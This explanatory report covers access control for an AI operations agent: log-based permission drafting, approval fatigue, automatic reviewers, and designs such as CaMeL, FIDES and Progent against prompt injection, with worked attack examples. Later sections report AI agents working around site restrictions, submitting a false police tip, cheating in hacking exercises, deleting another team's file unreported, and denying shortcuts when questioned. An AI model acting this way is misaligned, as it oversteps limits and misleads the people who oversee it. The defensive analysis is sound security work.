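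The protocol lets developers leave authorization out, but a developer who includes it must follow the OAuth rules to comply with the standard. Padilla, who calls OAuth optional, and Zhou and colleagues, who call it mandatory, are therefore both partly right. Defaults matter here as they did on the web. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that 35 percent of independently hosted servers were open to anyone, but none were on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts a login in front of every server. The sample was small, with only seven open servers.

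### What a month of logs leaves out

Once the agent has its own account, the firm can record its actions and draft rules from the record. The record will be incomplete. Suppose an action happens at random, on average once every *T* days. The chance that it happens on a given day is about 1/*T*, so the chance that it doesn't happen on any of *n* days is about (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*, which is close to

e^(−n/T)

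For an action that comes up once a quarter, *T* is about 91 days, so the probability that it doesn't appear in a 30-day log is e^(−30/91), or about 72 percent.

| The action happens on average | Missed by a 30-day log | Missed by a 90-day log | Missed by a 180-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Once a month | 37% | 5% | under 1% |
| Once a quarter | 72% | 37% | 14% |
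| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 61% |

To have only a 5 percent chance of missing an action, the log has to cover about three times the average time between occurrences, which is nine months for a once-a-quarter action. If the agent has 20 tasks that each come up about once a quarter, a 30-day log will probably miss about 14 of them.

Jobs with a fixed date are easier to catch, because even a short log will record a quarter-end job if it covers the end of the quarter. The firm should use the accounting calendar to choose its logging period and ask its staff about annual jobs.

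Logs can also make an agent appear to need more access than it does. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30 percent of the time. If the operations agent used the shell to look up a payment, the log shows shell use, but the billing tool might have worked just as well.

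A phone app's developer knows what the app is meant to do and can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no such developer, and that its model can act like many different programs depending on the request. Last month's log therefore shows only what the agent did for the tickets it received then, and a new kind of complaint may call for actions it has never taken.

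### Drafting rules about data instead of tools

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places where a policy can narrow an agent's permissions. For the operations agent, the rules might be:

- Tools: the agent has no shell.
- Steps: it can use the refund tool only while working on a billing ticket.
- Arguments: it can refund only payments by the clinic that wrote the ticket.
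- Data: the billing tool returns dates and amounts but no card details.
- Delegation: a second agent that helps with the ticket can't issue refunds.

The third rule is hard to express if the policy only lists permitted tools. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the data itself. Each permission pairs a resource with an action. Permission to read a calendar for June 2026, for example, looks like this:

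Year(2026)::Month(June), read

Resources form a tree, so permission for 2026 covers every month in it. Suppose an agent has permission to read June and requests all events from 20 June to 5 July. AC4A intercepts the call, and a function supplied by the calendar's developer translates it into the permissions it needs, to read June and to read July. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has. The permission to read July remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what is missing.

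The same permissions apply if the agent uses a web page. AC4A hides the forbidden parts of the page before the agent can see them. In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read flight data could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for that flight. It then needed another permission to read the credit card.

Sharma and Grossman show that AC4A works in two case studies but do not measure how often it makes mistakes. They consider the translation functions its most significant practical weakness, because somebody has to write one for every application and keep it current. If a function lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, an agent with permission to read only January will get the February data too. On web pages, any element that nobody has mapped stays visible to the agent.

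AC4A also can't compare amounts yet, so the dental firm would have to define "refund under $200" as a separate kind of resource. Permissions last until someone removes them, so if the firm lets the agent change one payment to handle a ticket, the agent can still change that payment next week.

### Asking a model to judge each request

Somebody still has to decide which permissions each task needs. Language models could do some of that work, but they are not yet reliable at drafting a permanent policy from existing access data. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) found that the models' rules sometimes allowed far too much access, and that on larger problems the models could not reliably produce a valid policy.

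Models have done better at writing rules for a single task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system in which a model drafts rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software enforces them. The model can tighten the rules as the task proceeds, but a person has to approve any change that would loosen them.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, give the model a smaller role. People write one fixed policy in advance, and the model only answers five questions about each tool call:

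- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or reveal private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the user's request justify the details of the call?

In their example, Alice tells her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking through her transactions, the agent reads a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send Eve the money instead. This is a prompt injection, an attacker's instructions placed in text that an agent reads. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the model should answer that the payment tool serves Alice's goal but that Alice's request does not justify paying Eve. The fixed policy refuses any such call and returns the reason to the agent, which can then pay Bob. A rule that allowed or banned all payments would either allow both transfers or block both.

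Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two models. The table shows how often the agent completed the user's task during an attack and how often the benchmark counted the attack as successful.

| Model | Tasks completed without MetaPermit | Tasks completed with it | Attacks successful without it | Attacks successful with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 62.8% | 53.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
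| Qwen3-235B | 62.4% | 50.1% | 26.5% | 0% |

The 0.1 percent consisted of six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and the agent never carried out the attack. But MetaPermit also stopped a lot of legitimate work, mostly on open-ended tasks. On everyday errands, the agent using Qwen completed 61 percent of tasks without MetaPermit and 15 percent with it.

MetaPermit's decisions also varied when the same request was repeated. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests 20 times each, and MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for only 42 percent of them. A model that simply answered "allow" or "deny" was consistent for 32 percent. On average, 90 percent of MetaPermit's verdicts on a request agreed, so for many of the inconsistent requests only a few verdicts differed. This still makes a trial in log-only mode less reliable, because MetaPermit may allow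 a refund during the trial and deny the same request once the firm starts blocking.

### From log-only mode to enforcement

Companies seem to have published very little about introducing such rules for agents in stages, so SELinux on Android and BeyondCorp are the best guides. The dental firm could proceed like this:

1. Block what the agent should never do, such as deleting tables. The engineer does this herself once or twice a year, so no ticket depends on it.
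2. Send refunds above $200 to a person.
3. Run the remaining rules in log-only mode past the end of a quarter, and have a person judge each violation.
4. Enforce those rules on one type of ticket at a time, starting with the simplest.
5. Refuse everything the rules do not mention.

The firm also needs a quick way to grant exceptions. When the scaffold refuses a request, it should send the ticket to a named colleague, who can grant the missing permission for that ticket only. The permission should expire automatically, because exceptions without an end date lasted for years at Google.

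With an exception process in place, the firm doesn't need a nine-month log. If a 30-day log has missed 14 quarterly tasks, those tasks will cause about one exception request a week at first. Each request delays a ticket until a colleague responds, which most clinics will tolerate. Without the exception process, each missed task would cause an outage that somebody has to fix under pressure, probably by giving the agent its old permissions back.

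### What Windows Vista's prompts achieved

Exceptions work only if the people who grant them pay attention. Microsoft tested this on a huge scale with User Account Control (UAC), which it introduced in Windows Vista. At the time, about 75 percent of Windows machines had a single account with full administrator rights, and many developers assumed their programs could change anything. Under UAC, programs ran with ordinary rights even when an administrator started them. If a program needed to change the system, Windows asked the user to approve on a protected screen that other programs could not imitate.

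In 2008, Microsoft vice president Fathi published the company's data on Vista's prompts in *User Account Control*. In the first months, users saw at least one prompt in half their sessions. People using administrator accounts at home approved 89 percent of prompts, and 91 percent after Vista's first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi was concerned that people were clicking out of habit.

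The prompts had more effect on software developers. The number of programs and tasks that triggered them fell from 775,312 to 168,149, as developers stopped requiring administrator rights their software didn't need. The share of sessions with a prompt fell to a third, though part of that drop came from people installing less software as their computers got older. Windows itself still caused about 40 percent of all prompts.

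Microsoft then redesigned the prompts for Windows 7, and in tests of new designs, 83 percent of participants could explain why a prompt had appeared. Microsoft also made the prompts less frequent. Its *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that, by default, Windows 7 would not prompt users when they changed Windows settings themselves, but would do so when other programs tried to change the computer.

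### What people catch when they approve nearly everything

Coding agents have repeated much of this history. Claude Code's users used to approve about 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share had reached 97 percent by August 2026.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. Measuring what reviewers miss requires planting dangerous requests, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6 percent) refused. About 17 percent refused when the prompt came early in the session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts.

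This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, so the real catch rate may be higher. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken the check. By June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. One person's settings always let the agent start another copy of itself without any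 restrictions.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Both companies responded by asking people less often. Anthropic introduced its sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Codex also runs in a sandbox and has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Both companies then added a second model to judge many of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval.

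Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 prompts.

The automatic reviewer thus approves about 99 percent of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users do. Its value depends on which requests it refuses. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that testers had stopped.

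Reviewers did less well in other tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17 percent of them, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Each company tested its own product on its own cases, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

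Anthropic shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, to make it harder to fool. The agent can't justify its actions to the reviewer, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer, which doesn't see what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security, and Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

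### Which requests a person should see

Refunds change live financial records, so the dental firm should have a person review a few of them. If the operations agent asked for approval of every database query on forty tickets a day, its reviewer could easily get more than 50 prompts before lunch. If it asked only about refunds over $200, there might be three requests a day. Each request should include the complaint, both payments and the proposed refund, so that the reviewer can judge it without searching.

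It may also help to ask users to approve the whole plan for a ticket instead of each step. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about quality rather than safety, but they show that people do read plans.

The scaffold must also ensure that one approval leads to only one refund. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash can carry out a single approval several times, even if each attempt uses a new single-use token. The service that issues the tokens must therefore keep a lasting count of how often each approval has been used. Without that count, the scaffold could crash just after paying the clinic $480, restart, and pay it again with the same approval.

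## When is it better to rebuild an agent than to add checks?

Even with fewer permissions and a person to approve large refunds, the dental-software firm's operations agent uses the same model to read a customer's ticket and decide what to do next. A prompt injection in the ticket can therefore influence every later step. Added checks can block some of those steps, but they don't change the design. A rebuilt agent can separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that decides on actions, so that the text can't determine which steps the agent takes.

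This separation makes an agent less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses such designs by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The designs deliberately stop an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks to improve security. An operator therefore needs to know how many tasks the agent could no longer do and how much protection it would gain.

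### CaMeL on one email

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line and makes all the tool calls. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

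1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it with its source, which is untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The address gets the email's label because it came from the email.
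4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy, which allows an email only to a trusted recipient. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, Eve. The planning model never reads the email, so the instruction can't add a step to the program. It might still cause the quarantined model to return Eve's address instead of Bob's. An earlier two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, would then have sent the reminder to Eve, but CaMeL's label lets the policy detect the substitution.

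*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each label also records who may read the value. CaMeL's developers call the labels capabilities, but unlike CHERI's capabilities, the labels describe data and don't grant access to it. They allow finer decisions than a sandbox can make. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

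CaMeL also improves privacy. The company that runs the planning model never receives the user's emails, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. But someone has to write and update the policies, and a policy that often asks the user for approval will cause approval fatigue.

### FIDES hides untrusted text from the model

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time after seeing the result of the last. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One shows whether the data is trusted, and the other shows who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter labels. If users A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, then a summary of both is open only to

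{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the model reads the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

Some tasks depend on what the text says. For example, to find out whether any email asks for a meeting, the agent can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. An attacker might change the answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy can reasonably allow it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the test tasks needed it.

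### Progent adds rules to an existing agent

Progent, in which a model drafts rules and ordinary software enforces them, does not change the agent's design. Its developers, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, say that an operator can add it with a few lines of code, or just by changing the addresses to which the agent sends its requests. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

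1. From the user's request, the model drafts a rule that lets the agent search only for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that let the agent read emails and post on Slack. These give the agent new permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that name. This change takes effect automatically.
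4. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to Eve. No rule lets the agent send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Progent does not rely on the model to judge whether a change loosens the rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and a solver, a program that can prove such relations, does the comparison. This answers a criticism of an earlier version in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), that hostile text in a tool's output might lead the model to relax the rules unnoticed. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

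Unlike CaMeL's planning model, an agent protected by Progent still reads Eve's instruction. Progent therefore can't prevent an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that makes the agent post a misleading summary.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with prompt injections that try to divert the agent. In their own test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though they approved every request for new permissions. They report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

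In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran Progent and CaMeL on the same 97 tasks and 629 attacks. They also tested their own system, SecureClaw, which keeps the agent's usual loop but puts software around it. A gateway replaces sensitive data with reference numbers and short summaries, and a separate program carries out only the exact request the policy approved.

The table compares these results with those of Costa and colleagues. The completion rates for FIDES are simple averages over the benchmark's four settings. The two tests used different models and set-ups, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable.

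| Test | Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Schmid | None | 70.1% | 31.5% |
| Ma and Schmid | Progent | 60.8% | 3.8% |
| Ma and Schmid | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0% |
| Ma and Schmid | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 0.6% |
| Costa and colleagues | None | 84% | 152 attacks |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES's policies on an ordinary agent | 42% | None |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES | 50% | None |

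In Ma and Schmid's test, CaMeL stopped the 24 attacks that got past Progent but completed about half as many tasks. If the operations agent completed fewer tasks in the same proportions, it would close about 35 of its 40 daily tickets with Progent and about 17 with CaMeL, leaving the rest to the firm's staff.

The FIDES results favour rebuilding if an operator insists on blocking every attack. Under the same kind of strict policy, the redesigned agent completed 50 percent of tasks, compared with 42 percent for the ordinary agent, which became untrusted as soon as it read an email. But FIDES blocked every attack in the benchmark partly because Costa and colleagues had labelled the fields those attacks used as untrusted. A real operator has to guess where attacks will come from.

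Ma and Schmid's comparison may be unfair to CaMeL. They developed a competing system and had to adapt the other systems' code to the benchmark. Their main runs also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A weak model is probably worse at writing a whole plan in advance than at working step by step.

Better models reduce the number of lost tasks. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent. But the protection may also be less necessary with better models. In Shi and colleagues' test, only 6.8 percent of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without protection, compared with 0.5 percent with Progent.

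However, a better model can't recover all the lost tasks. In about 44 percent of the banking tasks, the right steps depend on what a document or message says. One such task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to block when the file is untrusted.

### Advance checks, screens and shells

CaMeL checks its policy only when the agent calls a tool, so a plan can fail at its last step after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT, a later extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, tries to make CaMeL more practical by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take, and a program called a model checker searches all of them for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets that path as feedback and repairs the plan.

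Such rules can cover a whole task as well as single steps. The dental firm could require

Always(refunded ⇒ Eventually(ticket closed))

which means that every path with a refund must later close the ticket. This would catch a plan that forgets to close it, though not a crash between the two steps. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it may also reject some safe plans.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to rebuild this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it might meet, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The average plan had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of a plan's steps never ran. The rebuilt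 agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best ordinary ones. Attackers could still steer them into a branch that was already in the plan, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner. Foerster and colleagues say making the design usable took as much engineering as building earlier agents of this type.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested both approaches on agents with a shell, using a CaMeL-style control and Progent on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models where this was measured. Both controls were adapted for shell commands, so the results don't contradict the AgentDojo scores. A plausible reason for the failure is that a rule can check the recipient and amount in a tool like "send money", while one shell command can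 do almost anything. The operations agent has a shell, so the firm would have to replace the shell with narrow functions before it could expect much from CaMeL or Progent.

### What a rewrite costs now

Google left most of its old C++ in place and wrote new code in Rust, partly because rewriting a billion lines was not feasible. AI agents have since made some rewrites far less work. One example is decompilation, in which hobbyists reconstruct a video game's source code from the finished program. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that this used to be very difficult and slow, and that AI now does it easily. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some communities that did this work have given up.

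Decompilation suits AI agents because software can check the result against the original. The strictest form requires the reconstructed code to compile into exactly the same bytes as the game. An agent can make thousands of attempts overnight, and a program can reject every wrong one without human help.

Translations into Rust can use a similar check. When Google used AI to help translate an image library, it relied on differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to the old and new versions and compares their outputs. This is weaker than matching every byte, because the two versions may differ on an untested input.

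Passing such a check doesn't make code easy to maintain. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* blames "low-effort AI slop" for the closure of a major community tool. A firm that rebuilds an agent for security needs code its engineers can read, because they will have to judge whether the new separation works.

An agent's behaviour is harder to check than a game's code because there is no single correct output. The operations agent may handle the same ticket in two acceptable ways. The dental firm could replay old tickets on a test copy of its database and compare the resulting refunds with the ones its staff accepted at the time. A person would have to look at each difference, since some of the old refunds were surely wrong.

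A rebuilt agent may still make errors after a clean replay. If its error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* tickets is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean run on 1,000 refund tickets is still consistent with an error rate of up to roughly 0.3 percent. At ten refund tickets a day, that could mean about one wrong refund a month.

### Young scaffolds, older habits

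Scaffolds are much younger than the C and C++ code in the earlier retrofits. The Model Context Protocol dates from late 2024, and its authorization rules have already changed four times. An operator may have to rework a scaffold just to keep up with such changes, and can redesign it at the same time.

Rewriting a young scaffold also throws away less debugging than rewriting old code. Suppose flaws disappear as fast as Google estimates for Android, and new code starts with as many flaws as the old code once had. Rewriting ten-year-old code then multiplies its flaws by about fifty, while rewriting a one-year-old scaffold multiplies them by only 1.5. A small firm's scaffold probably improves more slowly than Android because fewer people look for flaws in it, so a rewrite would throw away even less debugging.

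The firm would have to replace more than the scaffold, though. The agent writes to the credit notes table at the end of the month, and an overnight program pays out the refunds recorded there. The firm has probably added a sentence to the agent's instructions each time it mishandled a ticket, and perhaps nobody remembers why each sentence is there. The support staff have learned which tickets they can leave to the agent, and clinics have come to expect an answer within minutes.

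AI can rewrite the scaffold's code in a few days, but it can't find a dependency that isn't recorded in any file or log. Google took years to move its last incompatible programs to BeyondCorp even though the new system worked, and the delay had little to do with the effort of writing code. Quick rewriting therefore helps most when an agent has few connections to other systems and the firm has good records of what the agent did.

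### Choosing task by task

The dental firm doesn't have to make one decision for the whole agent. It can rebuild a task if all of the following are true, and add checks if any of them is not:

- Text from outsiders can lead to an action that is serious or hard to undo.
- The staff can write down the steps before they have read the ticket.
- The firm has enough past cases to test the new version.
- The staff know which other programs and people depend on the result.

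Refunds for duplicate charges meet all four conditions. But the firm can't copy CaMeL unchanged, because CaMeL trusts the user's request and plans from it. Here the request is a ticket from a clinic, so an attacker who wrote the ticket would also write the plan. The firm should write the plan itself. A quarantined model would read the ticket and choose one of three answers: duplicate charge, other billing question, or neither. Ordinary code would then take the clinic's account number from the ticket system's login record, look for two equal payments in the same month, and refund one of them. Larger refunds would still go to a person.

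A prompt injection in the ticket could then change only which of the three answers the model gives. At worst, the code would refund a payment that really does look like a duplicate, and the money would go to the clinic that made it. Issuing the refund would hardly require an agent any more.

Unusual complaints fail the second condition because nobody can list the steps for handling one before reading the ticket. The old agent should keep handling these complaints, with added checks, but it should lose its permission to issue refunds once the new version has taken over refunds. The planned appointments agent has no existing users or habits to disrupt, so the firm can separate reading from acting from the start.

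The firm should add the refund limit to the scaffold first, even if it plans to rebuild the agent. The limit takes an afternoon to add, it protects the firm while the rebuilt version runs on old tickets, and the new code can reuse it.

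## Where does the comparison with old software fail?

Before adding checks to the X server, Ganapathy and colleagues stated three assumptions about it: nobody had written it with malicious intent, it would not try to defeat the checks, and it would not change its own code while running. The operating system could enforce part of this by comparing the server's program file with a stored fingerprint at every start and by making the code in memory read-only. But they assumed that any client, meaning a program that asks the server to draw windows, could be hostile.

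An agent has a part of each kind. Its scaffold is ordinary code, like the X server, and does nothing to resist a check. Its model sends requests, like an X client, and the operator cannot vouch for it. If the model can act only through a few narrow functions, it stays in the position of a client and the assumption holds. But the dental-software firm's operations agent has a shell on the machine that stores its scaffold, so the model could edit the scaffold, as if an X client could edit the server. The firm can copy both of the X server's protections by keeping the scaffold's files under an account whose files the shell cannot change, and by comparing them with a known good copy whenever the scaffold starts.

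Even if the check itself is protected, a blocked agent may look for another route, and it can come up with one that nobody planned. When SELinux refused a program access to a file, the program usually reported an error or stopped, because its developers had not written a second way to get the file.

### Agents that work around a refusal

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and reached data that a site had restricted. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

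Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when, on 18 July, it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

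Anthropic is changing Claude's training in response. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is the same remedy as the dental firm's network block, and it works without anyone predicting which route an agent will try. But an operator whose agent works on the web can't use it.

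A less drastic measure is to end the task at the first sign of trouble, because an agent that only receives a refusal can try another approach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Other companies' models behave in similar ways. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts how often models break the rules of its hacking exercises to take a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models and 9.1 percent for one of Anthropic's. AISI reports that in one run, a model used an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off an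 alert and did no damage. Hacking exercises reward looking for workarounds, so an agent that answers billing tickets probably breaks rules less often.

The evidence does not show that such agents are hostile. In the more serious security incidents Anthropic reported over the summer, it found that Claude kept to its assigned exercises, never tried to conceal evidence, and in some cases tried to stop the task. But in case studies, Anthropic's researchers have examined agents that altered records or hid a code change. An operator doesn't have to determine the agent's motive, because a $200 limit fails the same way whether the agent bypasses it out of malice or to finish a ticket.

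Security theory doesn't require cooperative software, since Anderson proposed the reference monitor with a hostile programmer in mind. But the people who retrofitted older systems could safely leave gaps open for a while, and an operator of agents often can't. Google's employees kept direct routes to some servers for years, and their design software used only the routes that its developers had built in. An agent might find and use such an exception on its first day.

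Persistence also helps make an agent useful, so a refusal should include a permitted next step. In the ActPlane tests, coding agents nearly always complied when the refusal explained how to comply. When the firm's scaffold blocks a refund, it could tell the agent to leave the ticket open for a colleague.

### Harm from permitted steps

A user may cut text from a top-secret window, and may paste text into an unclassified one, but doing one after the other leaks the secret. Ganapathy and colleagues could describe such a rule because their reference monitor has a memory. Its decision is a function

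event × state × policy → allow or refuse

where the state records the current security labels, and a second function updates the state as events occur.

A refund limit needs a memory too. If the only rule is a limit of $200 per refund, the operations agent can send one clinic six refunds of $180 and pay out $1,080 without breaking it. Suppose instead that the check keeps a running total *s* of what each clinic has received this month. It can then allow a further refund of *a* only if

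*s* + *a* ≤ *L*

where *L* is a monthly limit.

The firm has to think of each such total in advance. It can't list every harmful sequence of actions, because an agent that takes ten steps with 12 tools has 12¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 62 billion. Rules about results, such as the amount paid to a clinic or the number of records deleted in a day, cover many sequences at once. Information-flow designs such as FIDES do something similar for leaks by attaching labels that follow the data through every step.

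Some harms depend on facts that the check does not have. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The task required deleting files, so a rule against deletion would have blocked it. The agent needed to find out who was using the file before deleting it.

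This kind of trouble may be more common than unauthorized access. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness and 6.6 percent as unauthorized access, and one incident can have several labels. Nobody verified the reports. People may also notice a deleted folder sooner than an agent that logged in with a password it wasn't supposed to use, which would make unauthorized access look rarer than it is.

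Companies have long faced the same problem with their staff. A payroll clerk can steal through entries that the payroll program permits, and accountants catch this by comparing totals with bank statements. The dental firm can check its agent's refunds the same way, but it should do so more often than it would a clerk's, because an agent can issue far more refunds between bank statements.

### Mistakes that don't cause a crash

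When Google's hardened library stops a program at a bad access, engineers can investigate the crash. Ganapathy and colleagues likewise relied on memory protections that shut the server down when it misbehaves.

If a rule or a person wrongly approves a refund, the system keeps running, the log shows an approved refund, and the database has a valid entry. Customers won't reliably report the mistake either. A clinic that receives too little will write in, but one that gets the same $480 twice may keep quiet.

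Asking an agent about its actions afterwards is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about shortcuts they had taken, most would not admit to doing anything wrong, according to The Next Web.

The firm therefore has to look for wrong approvals deliberately. Suppose the agent issues 50 refunds a week and one in 200 is wrong. A colleague who examines ten at random each week will find the first wrong one after 20 weeks on average, because 1/(10 × 0.005) = 20. Examining all 50 would reduce that to four weeks. Either way, the reviewer would have to stay alert through a long run of correct refunds, which causes approval fatigue. A program should do as much of the comparison as possible. It can at least flag any clinic that received the same amount twice.

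### A different model overnight

A company that put a proxy in front of an old payroll program could expect the program to keep behaving the same way. But an agent's operator can swap its model by changing a line in its settings, and the agent may then behave very differently even though its hooks and permissions haven't changed.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives an idea of how much can change. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary they should respect. Gray Swan has tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and the table shows five of these models. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

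| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
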